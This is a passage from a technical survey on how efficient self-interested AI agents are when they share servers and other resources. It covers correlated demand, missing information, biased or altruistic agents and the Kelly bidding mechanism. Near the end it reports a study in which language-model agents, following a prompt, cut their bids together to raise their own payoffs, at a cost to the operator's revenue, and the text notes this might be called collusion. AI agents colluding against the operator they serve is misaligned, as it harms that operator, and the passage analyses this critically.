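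### Random demand and rare surges

Correa, Hoeksma and Schröder (2019), in *Network congestion games are robust to variable demand*, proved a result of this kind for large populations. Travellers belong to groups, and either everyone in a group travels or nobody does. Whether one group travels can depend in any way on whether the others do. With affine costs, the cost of equilibrium is at most 4/3 that of the best fixed plan, which assigns routes before anyone knows who will travel. They extended the result to finite smooth games with a random set of players.

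They found no bound relative to a planner who adapts to the actual demand. Their example uses two roads, which could also be servers. Server A always takes 1 second, and server B takes x seconds at load x. One instance has 100 groups of agents, each with a load of 0.1. In 999 rounds out of 1,000, exactly one group is active, chosen at random with equal probability. In the remaining round, all 100 are active.

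An active group cannot tell whether it is in an ordinary round or a surge. Given that it is active, the chance of a surge is about 9%. At equilibrium almost everyone uses B, which is nearly empty in an ordinary round and takes about 10 seconds in a surge. The total delay in a surge is about 100. A planner who saw the surge would send most of the load to A and keep the total to 9.75. Averaged over all rounds, the total delay at equilibrium is about 5.6 times the full-information optimum. With more groups and rarer surges, this ratio grows without limit.

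Most of the loss here also comes from missing information, since the 4/3 bound against the best fixed plan still holds. If someone announced each surge, the agents would use B only until it was as slow as A. The total delay in a surge would fall to 10, and the overall average would be within about 1% of the optimum.

Some bounds for identical servers hold even when agents' tasks are not independent. In *Selfish Routing with Incomplete Information*, Gairing, Monien and Tiemann (2006) studied n users who each place a private amount of traffic on one of m identical links. They proved that the sum of the users' expected delays is at most 1 + (n − 1)/m times the optimum. The bound follows because a user can always choose the link where it expects the least traffic from others, which is at most 1/m of their total, and because even in the best arrangement each user waits at least as long as its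 own traffic takes.

For 100 users and ten links, the bound is 10.9 whether the amounts of traffic are private or known. It is this large because this sum counts the delay of a tiny job behind a huge one in full instead of weighting it by traffic. Private information matters if the social cost is the expected delay of the worst-off user. For ten links, the ratio is then at most 1.9 when traffic is known, but it can come close to 10.9 for 100 users when traffic is private. Garg and Narahari (2005), in *Price of Anarchy of Network Routing Games with Incomplete Information*, also derived a bound on total expected delay for identical parallel links that does not depend on what the agents believe about each other's traffic.

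### Are AI agents' tasks independent?

Agents that work for unrelated customers probably have nearly independent tasks at any given moment. A common event can change that. If one provider has an outage, all the agents that relied on it look for a replacement at once. A major news item may send thousands of research agents to the same few sites. Agents that divide up one project also have correlated tasks, since a delay or a change of plan affects all of them. (Copies of one model may also choose alike when their tasks are unrelated, which is a different problem.)

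A common event does less harm if every agent knows about it. Cominetti and colleagues treat weather, equipment failures and sports events as known conditions, and assume independence only once those are fixed. By the same logic, if every agent knows that a provider is down, and their tasks are otherwise independent, the bound of 5/2 against the full-information optimum still holds during the outage. If the agents do not know, their tasks are correlated given what they know, and only the guarantee against the same-information optimum remains. Operators therefore have a reason to announce outages and surges in demand promptly.

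Agents that have not heard of an event can still infer from their own tasks how likely it is. In the surge example, an active group should put the chance of a surge at 9%, even though surges occur in only 0.1% of rounds. Correa and colleagues assume that travellers reason this way. They contrast this with an earlier model, where travellers use the overall distribution of demand and the price of anarchy can become arbitrarily large as demand becomes more variable. An AI agent that retries a failed call without considering that others have probably failed too makes the same mistake as the travellers in the earlier model.

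An operator can check its logs for correlation between the agents' tasks. If 100 agents are each independently active a tenth of the time, the number active at once has a standard deviation of 3. If the number varies much more than that under the same published conditions, the tasks are correlated in a way the agents have not been told about.

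## Does it hold when agents cannot see the state of the resource?

An agent may know every other agent's task and still not know whether a server is fast, overloaded or down. If cost functions are affine, the total cost at equilibrium is at most 5/2 times that of the best plan that uses the same information. There is no such limit relative to a planner who sees the true state, even if the agents coordinate perfectly.

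### Splitting the loss in two

The total loss is the product of two ratios:

equilibrium ÷ full-information optimum = (equilibrium ÷ same-information optimum) × (same-information optimum ÷ full-information optimum).

The coordination loss is the ratio of equilibrium to the same-information optimum, and the information loss is the ratio of that optimum to the full-information optimum. In the earlier example where server A takes 0 or 2 seconds, the coordination loss was 4/3 and the information loss was 3/2.

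According to *Bayesian Generalized Network Design* (2019), Alon and colleagues introduced the information loss as a separate criterion and called it "Bayesian ignorance". Better status reports can reduce it, but changing the agents' incentives can't, because it depends only on what the agents know and how their choices affect the group. A better rule for sharing out the servers can reduce only the coordination loss.

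### Why the coordination loss stays bounded

Suppose the state of the resources is random, and each agent sees a signal about it before choosing. The signals may be correlated with the state and with each other in any way. *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2026) models roads this way, giving each road an affine delay whose two coefficients depend on conditions such as weather or an earlier accident.

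The previous section's argument for correlated tasks also works for signals. Let s be an equilibrium, and let p be the best plan that tells each agent what to choose for each signal it might see. Each agent can follow its part of p knowing only its own signal, so at equilibrium no agent would gain by switching to its part. Once the state and the signals are fixed, s and p are ordinary combinations of choices. If the smoothness inequality holds for every such pair, then D(s) ≤ λ · C(p) + μ · C(s) in every state, and so on average. The expected equilibrium cost is therefore at most λ/(1 − μ) times the same-information optimum.

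The inequality must also hold with the same λ and μ in every state. Affine congestion games meet both conditions, because the inequality behind their bound involves only the loads, not the coefficients a and b. The coordination loss is therefore at most 5/2 in finite games and 4/3 in large populations. *The power of mediators* proves an equivalent result for games with benefits. In those games, equilibrium welfare is at least half the same-information optimum, no matter how the agents' private information is correlated.

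Bayesian equilibria exist in fairly general settings. *Bayesian Equilibria of Heterogeneous Non-Atomic Routing Games with Private Information* (2026) proves that exactly one exists when a coordinated fleet shares a road network with selfish drivers and both act on private, correlated messages about the roads.

The bound assumes that agents have correct beliefs about how signals relate to states. Suppose server A always takes 10 seconds, while server B takes 1 second nine times out of ten and 1,001 seconds otherwise, for an average of 101 seconds. An agent that believes B always takes 1 second will always choose it and wait, on average, about ten times as long as it needs to. The waiting times are constant, and therefore affine in load, but the bound of 5/2 doesn't apply because the agent is not at an equilibrium under the true probabilities.

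### What a learner has to get right

An agent that learns from experience does not need correct beliefs at the start, but ordinary low regret is no longer enough. Suppose that in each round one of two servers, chosen with equal probability, takes 11 seconds and the other takes 1. A status page shows which is faster, but the agent ignores it and always uses server A, waiting 6 seconds on average. Always using server B would also have averaged 6 seconds, so the agent has no regret in the ordinary sense. If it had followed the status page, it would have waited 1 second each time.

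The learner must therefore have low regret against every rule that maps signals to choices. In *Contextual Games*, Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2021) called regret against such rules "contextual regret" and proved that in a smooth game, average welfare is at least the usual fraction of what the best such rules would achieve, minus a term proportional to the agents' total contextual regret.

This standard is harder to meet. With 5 servers and 20 possible signals, there are 5²⁰ rules, or about 95 trillion. An agent can avoid trying them all by learning separately for each signal, but the number of rounds it needs then grows in proportion to the number of signals. Agents with detailed observations will rarely see the same signal twice, so they have to treat similar signals alike. Sessa and colleagues give an algorithm that does this, but it assumes that the best rule does not change abruptly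 between similar signals.

One study tested its algorithm in a simulation of the Sioux Falls road network, with 528 agents and five possible routes for each. Road capacities changed at random from round to round, and each agent saw the capacities of the roads it might use. Agents that used this information had shorter travel times and caused less congestion than agents running a similar algorithm that ignored it. After each round, agents also learned how busy all the roads on their possible routes had been, including those they had not taken. An AI agent calling a remote service usually gets less feedback, because it learns only how its own call went.

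### Why the information loss has no limit

Ten agents each have one job to run on one of ten servers. Only one server works, and nobody knows which, but each is equally likely. A job takes x seconds on the working server and x + 1,000 seconds on any other, where x is the number of jobs on that server. The extra 1,000 seconds might be a long timeout before the job runs elsewhere.

The servers all look alike to the agents, so the best they can do is spread out, one job per server. One job then takes 1 second and the other nine take 1,001 seconds each, for a total of 9,010 seconds. A planner who knew which server worked would send all ten jobs there, for a total of 100 seconds.

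| | Total seconds |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium, one job per server | 9,010 |
| Same-information optimum | 9,010 |
| Full-information optimum | 100 |

The coordination loss is exactly 1, and the information loss is 90.1. If every agent picks a server at random, which is also an equilibrium, the expected total rises only to 9,019. Raising the penalty from 1,000 seconds to a million would raise the information loss to about 90,000, and larger penalties would raise it further, so no constant can bound it. Better coordination could not improve these agents' result, but comparing them with the full-information optimum could give the impression that they were coordinating terribly.

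The bound also fails when we measure benefits instead of costs. *The Cost of Informing Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Maximum Coverage Problems* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and Marden, 2023) gives the example of a single agent that can pick one of R resources, only one of which has any value. An informed agent always picks the valuable resource, while an uninformed agent picks it with probability 1/R.

The loss can be smaller when the agents hold all the relevant information between them. Suppose there are 1,000 jobs and 1,000 servers with one place each, and each job has a random list of about 14 servers it can run on. A planner who saw all the lists could almost always fill nearly every server. If each job's agent knows only its own list, about 37% of the servers will stay idle under any plan. This is close to the worst case for the class of games in *The power of mediators* when the agents' information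 is independent. The paper proves that the same-information optimum is then at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the full-information optimum. With correlated information, that fraction can fall to the order of 1/√n for n agents.

Multiplying the worst coordination loss by the worst information loss can give too pessimistic a bound. When information is independent in these games, multiplying 1/2 by 63% guarantees only 32% of the full-information optimum, but the extension theorem directly proves a guarantee of 50%.

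### Agents with a common goal

When all agents want the lowest total cost, the best plan their information allows is an equilibrium, and if they follow it, any loss comes entirely from their limited information. Irani and Rabani (1996) studied such agents in *On the value of coordination in distributed decision making*, continuing work that Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou began in 1992. The agents jointly balance loads across machines or route circuits through a network, but each holds only part of the input. A directed graph specifies whose parts each agent may know about. Irani and Rabani asked which graph is best if each agent may know about only a limited number of others, and how good the solution gets as that number rises.

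In the earlier two-agent example with tied and flexible jobs, the average total was 3 seconds, against 2.5 for a planner. Suppose agent 1 can now see agent 2's task, but agent 2 can't see agent 1's. Agent 2 always sends a flexible job to B, and agent 1 sends a flexible job to whichever server agent 2 isn't using. The jobs then collide only when both are tied to A, so this one-way link is enough to bring the average total down to the planner's 2.5 seconds.

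Agents that one company deploys on one project probably fit this model better than a model of selfish drivers. If they duplicate each other's work or crowd onto one server, it may be because none of them knows what the others hold, and no price or penalty would fix that.

### When more information hurts

More information cannot raise the same-information optimum, because the best plan can always ignore it. It can raise the total cost at equilibrium, but by a factor of at most 5/2 in finite affine games and 4/3 in large populations. In the finite case, the new equilibrium costs at most 5/2 times the new same-information optimum. The new optimum is no higher than the old one, which is no higher than the cost of the old equilibrium. The same argument gives the 4/3 bound for large populations. In the ten-server example, extra information lowers the total cost by a factor of 90.

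Nachbar and Xu (2020), in *The Power of Signaling*, proved a related result for a designer who decides what to reveal about the state. Compared with revealing everything to everyone, the best selective disclosure lowers the total cost by at most a factor equal to the price of anarchy, and some games reach that factor. Compared with revealing nothing, the possible gain has no limit. An operator that publishes the full state of its servers therefore takes a bounded risk for a possibly unbounded gain. This assumes that the reports are true and that the agents settle at an equilibrium; out-of-date reports can do more damage.

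*Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) studies drivers who know about only some of the roads. The paradox occurs when drivers learn of more roads and end up worse off themselves. It extends Dietrich Braess's finding that a new or improved road can slow everyone down.

Suppose 100 jobs each need two steps. A job can run on server P and then Q, or on R and then S. P and S each take x/100 seconds when x jobs use them, while Q and R always take 1 second. At equilibrium, 50 jobs take each route and every job takes 1.5 seconds. Now the agents learn that a job can also go from P directly to S. P is never slower than R, and S is never slower than Q, so all 100 jobs can end up on P and S, where each job takes 2 seconds in total. *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* (Roman and Turrini, 2019) gives the road version of this example, with the same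 rise from 3/2 to 2. This is an increase by a factor of 4/3, the most that the argument above allows in a large population.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that the paradox cannot occur, whatever the delays on the links, in networks built by joining pieces of a certain kind end to end. In each piece, every route has at least one link that no other route uses. Parallel servers are a network of this kind. In any network with one origin and one destination that is not built this way, some delays produce the paradox.

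Their result rules out harm only to the agents that learn something new. Suppose that in the 100-job example from the first section, 50 agents know only of server A and the other 50 know of both servers. The first 50 wait 1 second each on A, and the others wait 0.5 seconds each on B, for the optimal total of 75 seconds. If the first 50 then learn of B, all the jobs can end up there. The newly informed agents still wait 1 second, but the others' wait rises from 0.5 seconds to 1, and the total rises to 100. Roman and Turrini showed that no network is immune to this kind of increase in the total wait across all agents.

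*Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Congestion Games* (Liu, Amin and Schwartz, 2016) examines how many drivers should know about accidents. Drivers in its model choose between a short road that is prone to accidents and a longer one that is not. Informing more drivers lowers the total cost up to a threshold, after which it has no effect or raises it.

The same pattern appears with two servers. Server A always takes 1 second. With x jobs, server B takes x/100 seconds on good days and x/20 seconds on bad days, and half of all days are bad. There are 100 jobs, each treated as a negligible share of the load.

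| Informed jobs | Average wait, informed | Average wait, uninformed | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 95 |
| 40 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 93.3 |
| 60 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 95 |
| 80 or more | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |

Informed jobs use B on good days and avoid it on bad ones. When few jobs are informed, this puts idle capacity to use. When 80 or more are informed, they fill B on good days until it is no faster than A, and no benefit remains. Between 40 and 80, each agent that becomes informed still gains, but makes the total worse. Liu and colleagues found that their model can also have a range where this happens, so a market could sell information to too many agents.

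*The benefit of ignorance for traffic through a random congestible network* (Saray, Pozderac and colleagues, 2025) models drivers crossing a large grid that mixes slow roads, which always take 1 unit of time, with fast roads, which take x units at load x. The drivers are unsure which roads are fast. They perceive each road's time as a weighted average of its true time and the time it would take if it were the other type. The weight on the wrong type is α/2, so drivers have perfect knowledge at α = 0 and cannot tell the two types apart at α = 1.

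In Pigou's example, any such ignorance reduces the total time. With α = 0.2, the equivalent of 10 jobs out of 100 moves to the slow server, and the total falls from 100 seconds to 91. With complete ignorance, the jobs split evenly, which gives the lowest possible total. In simulations of the grid, every level of ignorance below 2/3 lowered the average travel time or left it unchanged, whatever the mix of roads. The best level was about 2/3.

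That number arises because, at α = 2/3, drivers choose almost as a planner would. A fast road with load x appears to take (2x + 1)/3 and a slow road (2 + x)/3. A planner would judge a road by how much one more unit of traffic adds to the total delay, which is 2x on a fast road and 1 on a slow one. Adding 1 to each and dividing by 3 gives (2x + 1)/3 and 2/3. This does not change how routes compare, because every route across the grid has the same number of roads. The only remaining difference is the extra x/3 that drivers see on slow roads, which matters little because each slow road carries little traffic.

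This result does not support hiding information in general. The largest gain was only about 5%, because the price of anarchy in these networks is about 1.05. Complete ignorance made the outcome much worse in the grid, and where there are enough fast roads to cross the grid without using a slow one, the loss grows in proportion to the grid's size. The model also assumes a mild form of ignorance. Below α = 1, drivers' beliefs about each road always lean towards the truth, and they never mistake a slow road for a fast one, as they sometimes would with unreliable reports. Their uncertainty in effect works like a toll on the fast roads. Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2020) similarly found, in *The Value of Information in Selfish Routing*, that when internet users choose their own paths, less information about congestion tends to bring the outcome closer to the optimum.

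Informing agents can lower welfare even when each agent's payoff is exactly what it adds to that welfare. Ferguson and colleagues studied agents that each choose which resources to cover, such as drones choosing areas to watch, where a second agent on the same resource adds nothing. They proved that informing the agents can halve the welfare of the worst equilibrium but can't reduce it further.

In their example, agent 1 can cover site 1 or site 2, and agent 2 can cover site 2 or site 3. Site 1 is worth 1 and site 3 is worth nothing. Suppose site 2 is worth 1.01 with probability 0.9 and 0.9 otherwise, an average of 0.999. If the agents don't know its value, agent 1 chooses site 1 and agent 2 chooses site 2, for an expected welfare of 1.999. If they do know, there is an equilibrium in which agent 1 takes site 2 whenever it is worth 1.01, to gain the extra 0.01. Agent 2 is then left with the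 worthless site 3, since covering site 2 again adds nothing. Expected welfare in this equilibrium is 1.099, or 55% of its value when the agents don't know, and other numbers can bring this ratio arbitrarily close to half.

The better arrangement remains an equilibrium after the agents learn the value. Ferguson and colleagues proved that, with these payoffs, the best equilibrium never gets worse when agents learn more. However, information can create additional, bad equilibria, so informing agents is less risky for an operator who can steer them towards a good one.

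A coordinator that knows more than the agents can also push welfare below the usual guarantee of 1/2. *The power of mediators* gives an example that can be set up with 100 servers, each with room for one job. Fifty jobs are each tied to a random server, and another 50 can run anywhere and take priority over tied jobs. At the optimum, about 90 servers are busy. A perverse coordinator pairs each flexible job with a tied one and recommends the tied job's server. The flexible job can't tell which servers are free, so it has no reason to choose a different one. Only about 40 servers end up busy, or 44% of the optimum. The 1/2 bound still holds against the same-information optimum. Without advice, the flexible jobs could spread over 50 different servers, for about 70 busy servers in all, and 40 is more than half of that.

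### Agents that cannot see each other

In some systems the agents know the resources but not where the other agents are. Grimsman, Seaton and colleagues studied this in *The Cost of Denied Observation in Multiagent Submodular Optimization* (2020) for the valid utility games described earlier, in which welfare has diminishing returns. A "blind" agent cannot see the others' choices, and an "isolated" agent is also invisible to them. With k such agents in a large group, the guarantee falls from 1/2 to 1/(2 + k), so three of them lower it to 1/5.

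The five-agent example is less extreme. Each agent can cover either its own site or a shared site worth 5. The agents' own sites are worth 1, 3, 2, 4 and 6, and an agent's payoff is what it adds to the total value covered.

| Agents 3, 4 and 5 | Agents at the shared site, worst equilibrium | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| See and are seen | 4 | 17 |
| Blind | 3 and 4 | 15 |
| Isolated | 2, 3 and 4 | 12 |

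The optimum is 20, with agent 1 at the shared site and the others at their own. When agents 3 and 4 are blind, both go to the shared site because it is worth more than their own. If they are also invisible, agent 2 makes the same mistake. In valid utility games generally, making blind agents invisible does not lower the guarantee. But when agents receive exactly what they add, as in this example, the guarantee is 1/(1 + k) if at least one of the k blind agents is still visible, and lower if all of them are invisible.

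The guarantee declines because a blind agent in the model of Grimsman and colleagues acts as if nobody else were there. If it correctly predicted where the others would go, it would choose as well as an agent that could see them, and the guarantee would still be 1/2. So agents that cannot see each other's claims on a shared task list may do much better if they know that the others exist and what they usually pick.

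### Agents that disagree about values

Agents can also hold inconsistent estimates of what the resources are worth. *Mission Level Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Resource Allocation* (Konda, Chandan and Marden, 2021) lets each agent's estimate of a resource's value differ from the true value by up to a fraction δ. It assigns no probabilities to these errors and looks for the worst combination. With δ = 0.3, an agent may estimate the value of a resource worth 1 as 0.7 and that of a resource worth 0.54 as 0.702, and so prefer the one worth little more than half as much.

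The smoothness argument for valid utility games still gives a bound when errors scale payoffs in this way. At equilibrium, an agent's true payoff from switching is at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times its true current payoff. Replacing the usual equilibrium condition with this one lowers the guarantee from 1/2 to (1 − δ)/2 of the optimum, or 35% when δ = 0.3.

A designer who knows δ can choose payoffs that give the best guarantee for that level of error. Konda and colleagues also considered a designer who has to guess δ. They randomly generated 30 welfare functions for ten agents with a true δ of 0.3, and computed the guarantee for payoffs designed for other values. Underestimating δ weakened the guarantee less than overestimating it.

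## What if agents misjudge costs or do not act selfishly?

An agent can optimise consistently and still aim at something other than its own true cost. It may overestimate how busy a server is, avoid a server with erratic delays, or count the delay it causes others as part of its own cost. A bound can often absorb such a departure if it changes the agent's perceived costs in a fixed and known way. (Agents that simply pass up clear gains for themselves are a separate problem.)

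### Playing the wrong game

*Playing the Wrong Game* (Meir and Parkes, 2016) models large populations in which each agent acts on a perceived cost instead of the true one. At equilibrium, no agent can lower its perceived cost by switching. The "biased price of anarchy" is the true total cost of the worst such equilibrium divided by the lowest possible true total cost.

This ratio can be high even if both the true and the perceived costs are affine. Suppose agents send 100 jobs to two servers. Server A always takes 1 second per job, and server B takes x/5,000 seconds per job when it has x jobs, but the agents overestimate B's load a hundredfold. They act as if B took x/50 seconds, so 50 jobs go to each server and the total time is 50.5 seconds. If all the jobs went to B, the total would be 2 seconds. The ratio is about 25, and larger errors can raise it without limit.

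The smoothness condition therefore has to connect the two costs. Write c for the true cost of a resource, ĉ for its perceived cost, z for its load at equilibrium and y for its load at the optimum. The cost is (λ, μ)-biased-smooth if all loads y and z satisfy

c(z) · z + ĉ(z) · (y − z) ≤ λ · c(y) · y + μ · c(z) · z.

If ĉ equals c, the left side is c(z) · y and this is the ordinary condition. The proof changes in only one step. At equilibrium, every agent uses an option with the lowest perceived cost, so shifting traffic to the optimal loads while holding those perceived costs fixed cannot lower the total perceived cost. The sum of ĉ(z) · (y − z) over all resources is therefore at least zero. This makes the sum of the left side at least the true equilibrium cost, so that cost is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum, as before.

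### Agents that misread the load

Suppose every agent acts as if the load on each resource were ρ times its true value. For a resource with cost ax, the left side of the condition is a((1 − ρ)z² + ρyz). Since (y − ρz/2)² is never negative, ρyz ≤ y² + ρ²z²/4, and the left side is at most a(y² + (1 − ρ/2)²z²). Fixed delays also satisfy the condition, so λ is 1, μ is (1 − ρ/2)², and the bound is 4/(4ρ − ρ²). When ρ is above 2, other values of λ and μ give a better bound, ρ²/(4ρ − 4).

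In the original two-server example, A takes 1 second and B takes x/100 seconds. The results for 100 jobs, each a negligible share of the load, are:

| Perceived load ÷ true load (ρ) | Jobs on B | Total seconds | Actual ratio | General bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 1.33 | 2.29 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 67 | 77.8 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 50 | 75 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 25 | 81.25 | 1.08 | 1.33 |

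Agents that think B is twice as busy as it is reach the optimum, because their error exactly offsets the delay to other jobs that they would otherwise ignore. Underestimating B's load does no further harm here, since all the jobs go to B anyway, but it can in other cases. For example, if B takes x/50 seconds and the agents count only half its load, all 100 jobs still go there. The total is then 200 seconds, compared with an optimum of 87.5, and the ratio between them equals the bound of 2.29.

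Meir and Parkes give similar formulas for other biases. If neither the perceived cost nor the true cost ever exceeds 1.1 times the other, the bound for affine costs is 4/3 · 1.1², or about 1.61. A risk-averse agent may evaluate a delay as its average plus γ times its variance. If the variance is at most τ times the average, the bound is 4/3 · (1 + γτ).

### When agents have different biases

On parallel servers that all agents can use, no agent perceives a higher cost than it would if everyone shared its perceptions. If one did, every server used when perceptions are shared would now have to be busier, which is impossible with the same number of jobs. Agents that perceive costs correctly therefore wait no longer than they would if every agent perceived costs correctly. Meir and Parkes prove this for all series-parallel networks, which are built by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to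 end or side by side.

When all agents have the same origin and destination in such a network, the total loss is at most a constant times the average of the bounds for the individual biases. If a tenth of the agents overestimate load a hundredfold and the rest are correct, that average is about 3.7, although the bound for the biased agents alone is about 25. However, the constant is large (16/3 if true and perceived costs are all affine), so the result is more useful for estimating how the loss scales with the share of biased agents than for estimating its size.

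In other networks, a small minority of agents can greatly delay the rest. Suppose 100 agents each have a job that needs only one of two servers, and a server with x jobs takes (x/50)¹⁰ seconds to finish each one. If the jobs split evenly, each takes 1 second. If ten agents misjudge the costs and send their jobs through both servers, each server has 55 jobs and the other 90 agents wait 2.6 seconds. If the exponent were 50 instead of 10, they would wait 117 seconds.

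Meir and Parkes also give a bound that holds for any network but depends on the worst bias in the population. For affine costs and errors of up to 10% in either direction, the bound is about 2.9, compared with 1.61 when all agents make the same error. They left open whether finite games with mixed biases allow a similar analysis.

### Why altruism can make the worst case worse

An altruistic agent minimises its own cost plus w times the total cost of everyone else. It is selfish if w = 0 and weighs others' costs as heavily as its own if w = 1. Suppose it joins a resource with affine costs and x other users. Its own cost is a(x + 1) + b and it adds ax to the others' costs, so it acts as if its cost were a(1 + (1 + w)x) + b. A selfish agent that overestimates the others' load by a factor of 1 + w would act the same way, so for affine costs an analyst need not know whether an agent avoids busy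 servers because it is altruistic or because it overestimates their load.

Full altruism, which corresponds to ρ = 2 in a large population, gives the optimum there but worsens the guarantee in finite affine games. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* shows that the worst-case ratio in these finite games is exactly (5 + 4w)/(2 + w) when all agents have the same w, rising from 5/2 for selfish agents to 3 for full altruists. The proof uses a version of smoothness, so the bound also covers learners with low regret, measured by their perceived costs.

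In a variant of the earlier three-agent game, the ratio reaches 3. Each h now costs each of its users twice the number of users, while each g still costs each user the number of users. If all three agents choose their pairs, each agent's cost is 2 + 1 = 3 and the total is 9. If all choose their triples, each agent's cost is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and the total is 27.

Suppose one agent switches from its triple to its pair. Its own cost falls from 9 to 8, but the others' combined cost rises by 1, so the total is still 27. A selfish agent would switch, and the others would then gain by switching too, which leads to the optimum. A full altruist has no reason to switch, so the bad outcome is an equilibrium for altruists but not for selfish agents.

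Full altruists are at equilibrium whenever no single switch lowers the total cost, even if several switches together would lower it greatly. This can't happen in a large population with affine costs, because shifting a little traffic towards the optimum always lowers the total unless it is already at its minimum. In finite games, altruism improves the best equilibrium, which costs at most 2/(1 + w) times the optimum. With full altruism (w = 1), the optimum is therefore an equilibrium.

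*Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games* (Kleer and Schäfer, 2017) gives a single bound on the price of anarchy that covers both altruists and agents that underestimate the load. In this model, each agent counts itself once and every other user ρ times. The bound is (4ρ + 1)/(ρ + 1) when ρ is between about 0.625 and 2, and ρ + 1 when ρ is larger.

| Weight on other users (ρ) | Worst case, finite games | Worst case, large populations |
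|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 2.155 | 1.90 |
| 1 (selfish and correct) | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.07 |
| 2 (full altruism) | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.13 |

The value that minimises the worst case in finite games, about 0.625, makes the worst case worse in large populations. A designer training agents to weigh congestion therefore needs to know which kind of system the agents will work in. For systems with many small jobs, the large-population figures are probably the better guide.

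The effect of altruism also depends on the kind of game. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* covers three more cases:

- If each agent picks one server from the same list, equilibria without randomisation cost at most 4/(3 + w) times the optimum, so altruism helps. With randomisation, the ratio can approach 2 at any level of altruism.
- In valid utility games where additions never reduce welfare, the guarantee stays at 1/2 for any mixture of altruism levels.
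- If agents share the fixed cost of a service equally, the worst ratio for n agents is n/(1 − w), which has no limit as w approaches 1. Suppose ten agents share a subscription that costs 20, while an equally good one costs 1. An agent that switches alone saves 1 for itself but raises the group's spending by 1. With w = 0.5 these effects cancel, so all ten can stay with the expensive subscription.

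### Mixtures of altruists and selfish agents

When agents in finite affine games have different levels of altruism, the bound is (5 + 2h + 2l)/(2 − h + 2l), where h and l are the highest and lowest values of w. If every agent has w = 0.5, this is 2.8. If the values range from 0.4 to 0.6, it is about 3.2, and if some agents are selfish and others fully altruistic, it is 7.

Even in large populations, a mix of altruistic and selfish agents can do worse than selfish agents alone. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, proved that with affine costs on series-parallel networks, a population that is half altruistic and half selfish can have a total cost 1.5 times that of an entirely selfish one. This ratio is larger than 4/3, the maximum ratio of selfish traffic's total cost to the optimum. The harm is greatest at an even split and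 disappears as either group's share approaches zero.

We can reproduce the worst case with three servers and 100 agents, each with one small job. All agents can use server B, which takes x/50 seconds when x jobs use it. The 50 selfish agents can also use a server that always takes 1 second, and the 50 altruists can use one that always takes 2. Suppose the selfish agents are all on B, where each waits 1 second. An altruist that joined them would wait about 1 second and add 1 second to the others' combined delay, so switching from its 2-second server would not reduce the total. If the altruists all stay on that server, the total is 150 seconds. If they were selfish, they would take B, the other 50 agents would use their 1-second server, and the total would be 100 seconds. The total is higher with altruists because they leave B to agents that could have used another server without waiting longer.

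This example works because the two groups have different options. Brown cites earlier results showing that adding altruists never raises the total cost on parallel links open to everyone. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) studies which network structures guarantee that altruists don't worsen congestion.

### Language models in the Kelly mechanism

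The Kelly mechanism, which Frank Kelly proposed in 1997, divides a resource such as network capacity among agents in proportion to their bids, and each agent pays what it bid. Kelly showed that if agents treat the price as fixed, the allocation maximises the total value they get from the resource. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004) proves that if agents instead take into account how their own bids affect the price, the total value at a Nash equilibrium is still at least 3/4 of the maximum. This result assumes that each agent's value rises smoothly with its share and that additional amounts are never worth more than earlier ones.

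The loss arises because an agent with a large share gains by holding back its bid. Suppose one agent values the whole resource at 1, each of 100 others values it at 0.5, and each agent's value is proportional to its share. Total value is highest, at 1, when the first agent gets everything. But a higher bid raises the price of the share it already has, so at equilibrium it gets only about half the resource, and the total value is about 0.75. The guarantee is lower under weaker assumptions. *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations* (2014) proves a bound of 1/2 for coarse correlated equilibria, and for Bayes-Nash equilibria without randomisation.

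*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested agents built on Google's Gemini Pro in this mechanism. Each agent ran in a separate session and could not see the others' reasoning or valuations. A coordinator collected the bids simultaneously and reported the results before the next round. In the two-agent example, the full resource was worth 2 to each agent. At the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5, receives half the resource and has a net payoff of 0.5.

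The outcome depended heavily on the prompt:

- Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round only converged to the Nash equilibrium.
- Agents told to maximise their total payoff over many rounds changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on their random first moves.
- Agents that were not told how many rounds there would be switched unpredictably between short-term and long-term play.
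- A fourth prompt explained that if everyone cut their bids by the same factor, they would get the same shares for less money. It advised each agent to bid far below the Nash equilibrium, match low bids and punish high ones. In one run the two bids fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.2. Over three successive ten-round trials, the agents approached the highest joint payoff.

With more than two agents, cooperation also emerged when each agent could see every other agent's bid. When agents saw only the total of the bids, they behaved erratically and did not come close to the best joint payoff, even though an agent needs only the total to calculate its own best bid.

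Yao and colleagues conclude that language-model agents tend to cooperate when they have the opportunity. Their strongest evidence in the Kelly mechanism comes from a prompt that told the agents to cooperate and explained how, so it mainly shows that they can follow such advice. Their measure of welfare also subtracts payments, while the 3/4 theorem counts only the value of the resource. In the two-agent example, the agents value the resource equally, so its total value is 2 however they divide it, and the Nash equilibrium is already optimal by the theorem's standard. Cutting both bids to 0.1 raises each agent's net payoff to 0.9 only by reducing the operator's revenue from 1 to 0.2, which the operator might reasonably call collusion.

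### What a bound can absorb

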